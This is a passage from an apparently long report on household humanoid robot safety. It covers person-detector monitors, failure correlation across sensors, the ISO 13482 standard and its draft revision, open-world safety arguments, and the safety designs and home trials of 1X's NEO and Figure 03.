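The first is a count of people. Of every 100 people in the test images, the detector found 64.3 and missed 35.7. In images that the monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5 people for every 84.5 it found. Even if all 64.3 of the people it found were in accepted images, those images could contain at most 11.8 missed people (64.3 × 15.5 / 84.5). The monitor therefore rejected the images containing the other 23.9 or more, at least 67% of all missed people.

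The second estimate counts images and is based on AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a random unsafe image a higher suspicion score than a random safe one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, and the monitor's was 92.9%. If the suspicion scores of safe and unsafe images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC rejects about 67% of unsafe images when it rejects 5% of safe ones.

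Out of 1,000 images with a missed person, the monitor would reject about 670 and accept about 330. It would also reject 50 out of 1,000 good images, and each of these rejections could cause a needless stop.

A robot receives far more good images than bad ones. If the detector misses someone in one image out of 100, there are 99,000 good images for every 1,000 bad ones, and the monitor rejects 4,950 of the good ones. About 88% of its alarms are then false. At one image a second, the monitor would reject a good image about every 20 seconds on average, although false alarms would tend to come in runs because successive images are similar.

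The 5% may also be wrong for a home. The team set the threshold on photographs from the detector's training data, all of which contained at least one person. A household robot spends much of its time in rooms with nobody in view, and the test does not show how many of those images the monitor would reject. When the detector finds nobody, the monitor has to distinguish an empty room from a room with a missed child, which is the most important distinction for safety.

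The catch rate could also be too optimistic. The test photographs contain four people on average, and the detector is more likely to miss someone in a crowd. A monitor could therefore score well partly by recognising crowds, which would be of little use in a home with one toddler.

Even if the monitor reliably caught two thirds of the detector's misses, the system would fall far short of what a safety function needs. If the detector alone missed one approach in 1,000, one in 3,000 would still go unnoticed with the monitor. At ten approaches an hour, performance level b allows fewer than one missed approach in a million.

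### Unfamiliar images and unsafe images

KNN, ViM and GRAM are methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The team fitted them to safe images only and tested whether they would flag unsafe images as abnormal. On ordinary photographs, the methods' AUROC was between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing.

A diagram by Hodge and colleagues shows where their two kinds of gap lie. The region the model has learned is inside the operating domain. Gaps in the training data form the strip between the edge of the learned region and the edge of the domain, and failures of training are holes in the learned region.

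A garden is outside the domain of a household robot meant for indoor use. A guest in a costume may fall in the strip, because the training data contains few costumes. A woman kneeling behind an armchair in an ordinary living room may fall in a hole. Thousands of training images resemble that room, so a check for unfamiliar images is unlikely to reject the image, but the detector can still miss her.

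The opposite error also occurs. A detector may find everyone in a living room full of balloons, even if the room is unlike any training image. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods cannot reliably recognise even unfamiliar images. Some measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, but a network learns only the features it needs for its task. The researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a standard distance measure had an AUROC of only 53.7%. By the same reasoning, a person detector may compute much the same features for a child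 under a blanket as for a pile of cushions under one.

Other methods use the model's uncertainty about which label to assign. A further problem with these methods is that the detector may not have produced a box for a missed person, which leaves no confidence score to check. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested confidence scores on a detector that finds road users in laser scans. The AUROC was 43.6%, worse than guessing. They think this is because scenes with a missed object usually contain more objects, so at least one of them tends to get a high score.

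### Monitors for the domain, the input and the model

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by the problem they address:

- Operating-domain monitors check written limits, usually with instruments such as the drone's altimeter.
- Out-of-distribution monitors compare the input with the training data before the detector processes it. DLR's image statistics are an example.
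- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that the detector itself is failing, using its internal features or its output. The "model scope" is the set of inputs that one particular model handles correctly.

The Fraunhofer monitor belongs to the last group. KNN, ViM and GRAM are usually called out-of-distribution methods, but as the team used them they belong here too, because they also use the detector's features. Unlike them, the Fraunhofer monitor was trained on examples of the detector's own failures, which ties it to that detector. If the maker updates the detector, its mistakes change, and the maker has to train and test the monitor again.

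The survey's researchers tested one monitor of each type on their runway detector. Their out-of-model-scope monitor records the range of the detector's internal values during correct detections, then rejects images whose values fall outside that range. The table gives their results and those of Yatbaz and colleagues, converted to the same form as the worked example. The tasks are not the same, so only large differences between the results mean much.

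| Monitor | Caught, of 1,000 images or scans with an error | Rejected, of 1,000 good ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer monitor, people in photographs (estimate) | 670 | 50 |
| Operating-domain monitor, runways | 230 | 200 |
| Out-of-distribution monitor, runways | 200 | 190 |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor, runways | 200 | 80 |
| All three together, runways | 480 | 390 |
| TRIM, road users in laser scans, ordinary setting | 660 | 370 |
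| TRIM, set to catch 95% of errors | 950 | 760 |

On the runway images, only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better than random rejection. Combining all three monitors caught more errors, because each caught different ones, but it also raised more false alarms. The researchers conclude that these monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

TRIM is closer to the Fraunhofer monitor, since it also learned from labelled failures. It summarises the detector's internal features over several successive scans. At a similar catch rate, it rejected good scans about seven times as often as the Fraunhofer monitor is estimated to reject good photographs. Catching 95% of errors would mean stopping for three quarters of the good scans, so a household robot with such a monitor would hardly move.

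### The monitor has an operating domain too

A learned monitor may have the same weakness as the detector, because it also learned from a limited set of images. If dim light or a blanket causes the detector to miss a person, the monitor may fail to predict the miss. A second monitor to check the first would have the same problem.

In the runway tests, for example, the detector failed on 82% of the images with heavy visual noise added. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of these failures and rejected nearly half of the images that the detector still handled correctly. The noise had disturbed the internal values that the monitor relied on. The simple image statistics rejected every image, so they caught every failure.

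Zimmermann and colleagues respond that if an image is unfamiliar to either model, the two arrows will point in unrelated directions, and the monitor will reject the image by default. Two random arrows in 64 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine typically differs from 0 by about 0.125, so a chance value above 0.843 is extremely unlikely.

The calculation is right, but unfamiliar images do not necessarily produce random arrows. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, dogs produced features like those of cats. The team's own results also count against the argument, because the detector missed about 70% of the people in the sketches that the monitor accepted. The default rejection may work for images that are meaningless to both models, but it is unreliable for a hidden person who resembles furniture.

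### How independently do different models and sensors fail?

Every monitor can fail, but an imperfect one is still useful if it rarely misses the same people as the detector. If the detector misses one person in 100 and the monitor independently misses one in 100, both miss only one person in 10,000.

Decades ago, software engineers tried to get programs that fail independently by having separate teams write the same program. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which the versions did not fail independently, and the theorists' explanation that some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a person behind a sofa is hard to detect for any program that uses the same camera.

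Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often neural networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters, make errors on the same inputs. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 0.60, even when their designs, training data and starting values differed. If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.60, this is about 0.006, or once in 166 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if the failures were independent. The second system would therefore miss about 60% of what the first missed.

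Detectors share fewer errors when their designs differ more. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared pairs of detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting both misses and false alarms as errors. Two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong on an average of 14.5% of the objects. Given how often each was wrong, that figure would have been at most 3.6% if their errors were independent. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, overlapped least of the 21 pairs, with 7.1% shared errors against at most 3.9% under independence. Using different designs is therefore worthwhile, but even this pair shared nearly twice as many errors as independence would allow.

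A different kind of sensor should help more, because it has different physical limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this to argue for redundancy. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of metal objects, while bad weather affects a camera but metal objects do not. Fog tends to make a camera miss real objects and a laser scanner report objects that do not exist. A robot that stops when either the camera or the scanner reports a person is protected against the camera's misses, but it also makes extra stops.

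Some faults still affect every sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the system combines it, and calibration errors that shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each sensor appears to work normally. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* describes a train with two detection channels that have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Fog and snow can still cause both channels to fail. The paper expects at least one channel to recognise such weather and report a fault, and it proposes a statistical test of whether the remaining errors are independent.

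In a home, a thermal camera could find a child whom an ordinary camera misses in the dark. But a thick blanket would hide the child's shape and much of their warmth, so both cameras could miss the child. A maker can measure how often the thermal camera also misses people the ordinary camera missed, without assuming that the cameras fail independently, by collecting those cases and counting how many the thermal camera finds.

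Such cases are hard to collect, though, and a modest number gives only a loose bound on the miss rate. If the thermal camera found all of 100 children whom the ordinary camera had missed, the maker could conclude with 95% confidence only that the thermal camera misses fewer than about 3% of such children. If the ordinary camera's detector misses one approach in 1,000, the upper bound on the joint miss rate would be about one in 33,000. At ten approaches an hour, that bound is still some 30 times too high for level b. The result would also apply only to homes and hiding places like those in the trial.

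## The home robot standard and the argument that homes cannot be bounded

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that help people outside industry, including household robots. Under it, the maker states what the robot is for, works out what could go wrong and reduces each risk until it is acceptable. The standard does not list permitted rooms or residents, so a limit on the person detector, such as "adults only", is useful only if the maker can justify it through that process.

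### From intended use to required reliability

The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch things, support a person's body or carry people. It describes them as serving users "irrespective of age or capability". Where appropriate, it also covers domestic animals and property, so a maker may have to consider pets as well as people.

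The standard applies to the robot's intended use and to conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. Suppose a company sells a laundry-folding robot "for households of adults", and a grandchild comes to stay for the weekend. A warehouse would turn the child away, but a home would not. The visit is outside the intended use but foreseeable, so the risk assessment has to include it.

The maker can reduce a risk by changing the design (a lighter arm), adding a safeguard (a sensor that stops the arm) or informing users (a warning in the manual). The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a heading for each of these measures under most hazards, followed by one for verification and validation. The order matters because ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risks, reserves information for the risk that remains after the other two measures.

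If a safeguard depends on the robot's controls, the maker must also decide how reliable they have to be. The draft bases this on how severe the injury could be, how probable the event is and whether the person could avoid it. ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels, has a similar chart. Suppose a robot's arm could seriously injure someone and people are often near it. The chart gives level d if they can usually step back, and level e if they cannot, as with a baby on a rug. Level e has a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is ten times stricter than the limit for level d. With ten approaches an hour and no other protection, the detector could miss at most one approach in 100 million.

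A lighter, slower arm may help more than a better detector. If the worst injury is a bruise, the same chart gives level c, even for someone who cannot move away, and the limit for level c is 30 times looser than the limit for level e. But it is hard to know what injures a baby. The 2014 edition states that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed when ISO published it.

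### What the second edition changes

ISO has replaced "personal care robots" in the standard's title with "service robots", which can work for businesses as well as private people. The 2024 draft removes the clauses on robots that carry people, gives wearable robots their own chapter, and adds requirements on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. It also applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within its scope. The draft would therefore cover a humanoid that its maker sells for both warehouses and homes, even if it were mainly an industrial machine.

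The draft's statement of scope no longer mentions animals and says that the document is "limited primarily to human safety". The word "primarily" doesn't exclude animals entirely, but the draft gives a maker who wants to ignore pets more support than the 2014 edition did.

Several headings in the draft concern an operating domain, including those on environmental conditions, object sensing and limits to operational spaces. One annex gives examples of operational spaces, and another shows how to set up a safeguarded one. A maker can therefore limit where the robot works, but still has to consider who might enter that space.

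According to a footnote in the draft, makers who borrow numbers from industry should consider whether the data in two older standards suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of these is ISO 13855, the standard on approach speeds. A stopping distance that is correct for a worker walking towards a machine may be wrong for a child who runs towards the robot or someone who falls towards it.

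The new edition may not be in force yet. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as being in the approval phase in June 2026. A catalogue entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives a publication date of 22 March 2026 but also the status "Not Published". The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but a webinar title is weak evidence that a standard has been published. Unless ISO has published the revision since June, the 2014 edition is still current.

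The delay matters because the market is growing quickly. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that makers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, compared with roughly 2,500 in 2024, although these figures cover every kind of workplace as well as homes. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety and that work on key safety standards lags behind the technology.

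### Lee's argument against bounding the home

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves the hardest problem open. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, an IEEE Spectrum interview from 19 May 2026, he responds to the suggestion that engineers should simply define a home robot's operating limits better. Designers of industrial robots can usually bound the task, the workspace and the people. A home robot has to cope with elderly residents, children, visitors, pets, clutter and tight spaces. "Those aren't edge cases," Lee says. "Those are the baseline." In his view, a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standardised rooms is not really a domestic humanoid.

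Lee claims that nobody can keep a home within a narrow operating domain, and that a robot restricted to such a domain would be less useful. These claims need different evidence. If the first were true without exception, the second would hardly matter, because nobody could build the restricted robot.

The table takes four possible restrictions and considers each claim separately. The entries are judgements about ordinary households.

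| Restriction | Can a household keep to it? | What the robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Works only in a closed utility room | Yes, if opening the door stops the robot | Tidy, cook, or carry things between rooms |
| Works only when everyone is out | For part of most weekdays in some homes, never in others | Hand things to people, or help someone who rarely goes out |
| Works only near adults | Not reliably, because visitors bring children | Little in a home without children, most things in a family home |
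| Works only on clear floors | For an hour or so after someone tidies | Tidy up, which may be why the family bought it |

Lee's first claim therefore doesn't hold for every home and every task, because a household can close off a utility room about as well as a factory can close off a workcell. The claim is right about a robot that moves freely through a family home, which is the product Lee has in mind.

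The second claim holds in every row, but the loss varies greatly between households. If the robot may work only when everyone is out, a couple who both work outside the home might still get their laundry and washing-up done between nine and five on weekdays, but someone of 85 who seldom leaves the flat would get almost no help. Lee points out that older adults are often the main intended users of domestic care robots, so this rule excludes many of the people who most need help.

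### People change their behaviour around a robot

Lee's other, less familiar objection is that safety depends on the human and the robot together, because each changes what the other does next. A toddler may follow the robot from room to room, an unsteady grandfather may grab its arm for support, and a dog may hide from it under the table it is about to clear.

This is a problem for anyone who derives an operating domain from recordings. Suppose a maker films 100 homes before delivering any robots and finds that children stay at least 2 metres from an adult unloading the dishwasher. The maker sets the detector's minimum distance at 2 metres. Once a robot does the unloading, children come up to touch it, and the recorded distances no longer apply. A second set of recordings, with the robot present, would partly fix this, but children may also behave differently in the first week than after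 six months.

Lee notes that companies reportedly pay contract workers around the world to record their chores, and he expects robots to learn about real household variety from these recordings. This is more plausible for sinks, cupboards and ways of folding a shirt than for person detection, because a recording of an adult doing chores can contain very few toddlers, and none reacting to a robot.

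Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal. An overall detection rate can hide poor detection of one group. Suppose a detector misses 1% of approaches by adults and 20% of approaches by a toddler, and that 950 of every 1,000 approaches are by adults. It misses 9.5 adult approaches and 10 toddler approaches, so its overall detection rate is 98%. A maker could truthfully print that figure, but it would not tell the toddler's family that the detector misses one in five of the child's approaches. Somebody has to decide whether the standard should require separate rates, and for which groups. Lee regards this as a value judgement and objects that older people have little say in the working groups that make it.

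Lee's complaint about ISO 13482, as reported in IEEE Spectrum, is narrower than the article's introduction might suggest. Lee says the standard has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship between people and robots. The 2024 draft does have headings for verifying autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot, as well as a mandatory annex on the performance of safety functions. Other annexes relate the draft to EU machinery law, which would have to provide the enforcement because ISO standards are voluntary in themselves. None of this provides a test of how a toddler changes behaviour around a moving robot, so Lee's complaint could well be right.

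### What a warning can do

A maker might reply that every product has limits, and that parents can decide for themselves if the manual includes the warning "Do not use when children under 12 are present". This reply is partly persuasive, because people do keep children away from ovens and lawn mowers. Buyers without children can also learn from the warning that the robot may suit them.

But an oven stays in one place, and a parent using it is usually in the room. People buy a household robot so that they can do something else while it works. A parent who has to keep a toddler out of the kitchen for two hours while the robot cleans will sometimes fail, and the maker can foresee this before selling any robots.

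Suppose the robot runs for two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, and a warning leads the family to keep the toddler away for 95% of that time. The toddler is still near the robot for about 36 hours a year. If the toddler approaches ten times an hour when present, that averages one approach for every two hours the robot runs. To stay below the limit for performance level b, the detector could then miss at most one approach in 50,000, compared with one in a million if the toddler were always there.

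So a warning that families mostly obey would be worth having because it would make the detector's task 20 times easier, though still not easy. The 95% obedience rate is also a guess, and it probably falls as months pass without an accident, whereas a switch on the kitchen door doesn't become less effective over time.

A warning alone leaves "no children" as an assumed condition. If the maker also relies on the warning to justify a detector that performs poorly on children, the maker reverses the order in ISO 12100 by using the manual in place of a safeguard.

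### What detector tests imply for children, people on the floor and pets

Lee's argument is about what homes contain, and he gives no miss rates. The closest measurements come from other settings. Kramer and colleagues' rescue detector did far worse on people lying down than on people walking. In Agarwal and colleagues' rendered construction scenes, shrinking the standing figures lowered their detector's recall by about 11 points, which hints at the effect of size.

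A toddler is about half as tall as an adult and fills about a quarter as many pixels at the same distance. The construction result therefore suggests that children are harder to detect, but the figures it used were adult-shaped. Shorter distances indoors may also offset the effect, since a child 2 metres away can fill more of the image than a worker across a building site.

Very short distances cause a different problem. Suppose a humanoid's camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, points straight ahead and can see 30 degrees downward. A crawling baby 40 centimetres high is entirely out of view when closer than about 1.9 metres. Training can't help the robot detect a baby who is not in the image, so the maker needs a lower camera or a head that tilts, and the robot has to keep track of a baby who has just crawled out of view.

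None of these are household measurements. The everyday photographs that Zimmermann and colleagues used include children and pets, but the published results combine all people into one figure. Older pedestrian detectors were trained on street scenes, where most people are upright and several metres away, so their scores are mainly of historical interest when assessing detection in a living room. Measuring how well a detector finds crawling babies at home requires tests on crawling babies in real homes, or on realistic dummies where a test would be dangerous.

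Such tests would have to be large. A detector would have to spot crawling babies in about 300 approaches without a miss for the maker to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1% of such approaches. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 approaches without a miss. The maker would need separate totals for toddlers, people lying on the floor and wheelchair users, because success with one group is weak evidence of success with another.

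Whether confusing a pet with a person is dangerous depends partly on how the maker designs the robot. If the robot keeps the same distance from a dog as from a baby, mistaking one for the other does no harm. The mistake becomes dangerous only when the maker lets the robot pass closer to dogs so that it can get its work done. The 2014 edition includes animals, which gives makers a reason to treat both alike, but that reason is weaker in the 2024 draft. The drawback of treating both alike is that the robot stops for every dog, so it may get little done in homes where the dog rarely leaves the room.

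### Protection in situations nobody tested

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, start from a premise close to Lee's in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper with no experiments of its own. They accept that household robots will meet unfamiliar situations and often fail at their tasks, but they ask that specified protections against physical harm continue to hold when this happens. They call this open-world safety.

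The distinction between failing at a task and failing to protect people is useful. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements a day. A family could tolerate 100 dropped socks, but not one dropped kettle with a child underneath. The Berkeley team describes an acceptable failure as "safe non-completion", in which the robot gives up the task but leaves nobody in danger.

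In the main example, which does not involve person detection, a resident asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can move without touching the pitcher and still drag it off the table. A check for direct collisions would pass, because the programmed rule ("keep the arm away from the pitcher") no longer matches the actual requirement ("do not break the pitcher").

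The paper uses two terms for what has to remain true:

- Protection validity means that the rules the robot is following correctly express the safety requirement, given the present scene and what happened earlier.
- Protection viability means that the robot still has some way to obey those rules.

For a person detector, validity fails when a child crawls behind the sofa and the robot goes back to the rules for an empty room. The team proposes keeping a restriction in force until the robot has evidence that it can be lifted. A child who came in and has not visibly left would still count as present. The reset button in the factory example works the same way. The count at NVIDIA's dock shows how this can go wrong, since one missed crossing leaves the record false. The proposal also cannot help with a child who was already behind the sofa when someone switched the robot on.

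Viability depends heavily on what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed robot arm holding water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. If the water had been hot, the slower stop would have been safer, provided the robot had the extra 0.14 seconds.

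In a home, stopping may not prevent a collision. Suppose a robot carries a hot drink at half a metre a second, needs half a second to detect a child and then takes 0.87 seconds to stop. A child running towards it at 2 metres a second covers 2.7 metres in that time, and the robot covers almost another half metre. They collide unless the robot detects the child from about 3.2 metres away. If the child comes through a door 2 metres away, the robot has no viable way to avoid contact. It would have had to slow down, or hold the drink on the far side of its body, before anyone appeared.

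Other research the team cites suggests that validity is often the weaker of the two. A system called CORE works out safety rules from camera images and keeps the robot within the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from errors in interpreting the scene or placing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are few, but the pattern matches the one at NVIDIA's dock.

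### The two assumptions as an operating domain

Open-world safety, as the paper describes it, depends on two assumptions, although the term suggests safety without an operating domain. The first is that failed parts of the robot cannot bypass the safety mechanism. The second is that the robot still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. If harm can no longer be prevented, the aim is to limit it.

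The protection should work under these conditions, so they do form an operating domain, although none of them refers to rooms or residents. The table splits the second assumption into its three parts and shows how a maker could maintain each condition.

| Condition | How a maker could hold it | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Failed parts cannot bypass the safety mechanism | Separate safety hardware between the AI software and the motors | Enforced by design |
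| Enough control | Sensors for grip, balance, load and brakes | Monitored |
| Enough time | Low speed, especially near doors and corners | Enforced in part: people can still run into the robot |
| Enough information | Extra cameras or other sensors, which can all miss the same person | Mostly assumed |

This is a better way to define a home robot's domain than a list of permitted household members. The maker can ensure that the first two conditions hold in every home, whoever lives there, and can partly ensure the third. This partly answers Lee's objection, because "can stop within 30 centimetres", unlike "adults only", can still be checked when the grandchildren arrive.

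The weak point is the information that the second assumption requires. The paper's table of situations that the robot should handle includes one in which "a person is missed", and gives blocking the unsafe movement as the right outcome. A second sensor can trigger the block if it detects the person, but if every sensor misses a child under a blanket, the robot lacks the information it needs. The situation is then outside the paper's domain and the robot doesn't detect this, which can also happen when the domain is defined by a written list of conditions.

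The paper also suggests treating unresolved facts as unknown instead of safe, which is part of the remedy. Applied to people, this means the robot should enter a space only where its sensors show bare floor, not merely because its detector found nobody there. The robot then treats a heaped blanket as an obstacle and drives round it, whether or not a child is underneath, just as an industrial truck stops for a pillar. Driving therefore depends much less on person detection.

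It works less well for a robot with hands. A robot that picks up laundry has to grasp heaps of cloth, and one that makes beds has to pull back covers. Either robot could press gently first or use a thermal camera, but these checks could miss a sleeping baby who is still and well insulated. It could also ask a resident to check, but a robot that needs someone to lift every blanket saves them little work. Tsai and colleagues accept a narrower deployment envelope as a complement to their proposal, for conditions that a robot cannot handle. For a laundry robot, that could mean taking clothes only from a basket that an adult has filled.

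## Humanoids in homes: 1X's NEO and Figure's thirty-home test

NEO is a two-legged robot, 1.68 metres tall, that the Norwegian-American company 1X is selling to households for chores such as folding laundry and unloading the dishwasher. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026), a Polish article from July, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and says NEO was expected to reach American homes late in 2026. 1X cannot choose or train the people NEO will meet there, so it has mainly responded by making the robot light and soft, so that it does less harm if it fails to detect someone and hits them.

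### What 1X limits in writing

1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) limit NEO to "personal, domestic use only". This bars customers from reselling the robot, but the terms contain no rules about children, pets, stairs, hot objects or closed rooms. Such rules may appear in the manual or in the Terms of Sale, which 1X presents only at purchase. The pre-order terms also describe all published specifications as "no more than a general illustration", so 1X does not guarantee any of the figures below.

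1X's product page, *NEO*, gives some physical limits. The robot can carry 25 kilograms and hold about 8 kilograms with one arm. Its hands can go under water, but its body is only splash-proof. The specifications do not include the smallest person NEO can detect, the darkest room it can work in or the distance it keeps from people.

Makers of much smaller robots publish stricter rules. In its *Safety Information* for a household robot, SwitchBot asks owners to supervise children and pets while the device is running. Families will often ignore that rule, but it at least shows owners what condition the maker assumes.

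1X says owners can schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner home". A household that ran NEO only when everyone was out would hardly need person detection. But 1X also sells NEO as a companion that tells jokes, answers questions and responds to gestures, so its intended use includes being close to people.

It is too early to compare these limits with what owners do. On 9 October 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described NEO as available for pre-order. Two weeks later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described it as already on sale but operated by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset. 1X appears not to have published how many it has delivered.

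### A remote operator as a monitor

1X says NEO works autonomously by default. If the robot cannot do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee, called an Expert, guides it remotely. Mielnik expects operators to control the early robots, so operators may have a larger role at first than 1X's description suggests.

An operator could be a better monitor than any of the programs in the earlier cases. A person who sees a small foot sticking out of a blanket knows at once that a child is underneath. But the operator sees only through the robot's cameras and can't see a baby outside their view. If transmitting the video and commands takes 0.2 seconds in total and the operator needs 0.6 seconds to react, NEO travels 1.1 metres at its walking speed of 1.4 metres a second before it begins to stop. The operator is also busy with the chore, and nobody is watching once the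 session ends.

Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere, with a phone app and a headset. Omron requires a training course for everyone who works near its factory robots. An owner steering NEO remotely, or a teenager who borrows the phone, has probably had no such training.

### How a light, soft robot reduces harm

1X reports a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250 for NEO. Car engineers use HIC to score blows to the head. For an impact lasting T seconds at a constant acceleration a, measured in multiples of gravity, the score is T × a^2.5. When the acceleration varies, engineers use its average over whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest score.

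Padding lowers the score by spreading the same change of speed over a longer time. If a soft covering doubles that time, the acceleration halves and the score falls by a factor of 2.8. NEO's covering is a flexible plastic lattice around the hardware, with a knitted suit on top.

Low total weight helps too, but the weight of the part that hits matters more. A 30-kilogram robot and a 129-kilogram Digit 5 would both push a freely moving 4.5-kilogram head to nearly their own walking speed. A hand moving at 8 metres a second, however, changes the head's speed by about 1.5 metres a second if its effective mass is 1 kilogram. If heavy gears and motors raise the effective mass to 5 kilograms, the change is 4.2 metres a second, and the score is about 14 times as high for the same contact time. Both figures assume that the hand and head move on together. NEO's motors pull on tendons, which 1X says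 keeps the inertia of the moving parts low. An outside push can also move the joints easily, so the arm can give way on contact.

A score below 250 is low. US crash-test rules allow up to 700 for a dummy of an average man, 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old. But 1X does not state which part of NEO hit the test head, how fast it was moving or whether the head was an adult's. The speed matters because the score rises with speed to the power of 2.5. With the same moving mass and contact time, a blow at 8 metres a second, the top speed 1X gives for the hands, scores about 78 times as high as one at walking speed.

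NEO's limits on force are less certain than its weight. 1X says the robot can lift 70 kilograms, which takes about 690 newtons, so it is not too weak to press hard. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control. These can limit how hard a hand presses, but unlike the padding, they depend on working sensors and software.

Unlike a rule about residents, this approach also covers visitors, because the robot's weight doesn't depend on who is in the home. NEO has become a little heavier during development, though. In 2024, The Robot Report gave its planned weight as 25 kilograms, compared with 57 for Tesla's second-generation Optimus and 70 for Figure 02.

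### Falls, loads and people on the floor

The energy of a collision gives a rough idea of which situations a light body makes safer. The table uses 1X's figures, except for the hand's mass, which is the value assumed above. The calculation for the fall puts the centre of mass at half the robot's height, which is also an assumption.

| Situation | Moving mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO walks into someone | 30 kg | 1.4 m/s | 29 joules |
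| NEO's hand hits someone at top speed | 1 kg | 8 m/s | 32 joules |
| NEO walks into someone with its heaviest load | 55 kg | 1.4 m/s | 54 joules |
| NEO falls over | 30 kg | increases during the fall | about 250 joules |
| NEO runs into someone at top speed | 30 kg | 6.2 m/s | about 580 joules |

1X could remove the last row by capping NEO's speed indoors. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes a robot that moves slowly, but the specifications don't list a reduced maximum speed for use near people. Falls are harder to rule out, because NEO has to balance and might trip over a toy or lose power. NEO weighs less than a quarter as much as Digit 5, so a fall would do less damage, but it would still involve more than eight times the energy of NEO walking into someone.

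NEO's padding covers the robot but not what it carries. A glass dish is still hard, and hot soup can burn a child however gently the arm moves. 1X would need a rule that NEO must not carry hot liquids, or must carry them only with a lid on. Software enforcing that rule would have to recognise a full kettle, which is another detection task.

The same collision also moves a child faster than an adult. If NEO walks into a 75-kilogram adult and the two move together after the impact, their common speed is 0.4 metres a second. With a 12-kilogram toddler it is 1 metre a second, and the toddler is much more likely to fall. The worst injury may then come from hitting the floor or the corner of a table, which a test of the robot's contact with a head does not measure.

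NEO's soft design gives the least protection to a baby lying on a rug. With each step, NEO puts its whole weight on one foot, a force of about 290 newtons, or 540 with its heaviest load. A soft shoe spreads that force over a larger area but does not reduce it. NEO therefore still has to detect people on the floor, where Kramer and colleagues' rescue detector did badly. The soft design lowers the required detection reliability most for upright adults, whom detectors usually find.

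### Figure's test in thirty rented homes

The Californian company Figure has published results from more homes than 1X has. On 17 September 2026 it introduced Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its humanoid Figure 03. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training".

The robot completed 56% of the trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A version that had not first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of human behaviour data, completed 9%. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials, an average of 14 per home, and describes the evaluation as blind.

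The fullest account of the rules is 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service. There were three chores:

- Tidying a living room meant putting away all of 13 to 15 toys.
- Folding towels meant folding them completely and placing them in a basket.
- Making a bed meant moving the pillows and the corners of the cover to the top third of the bed and leaving the cover flat.

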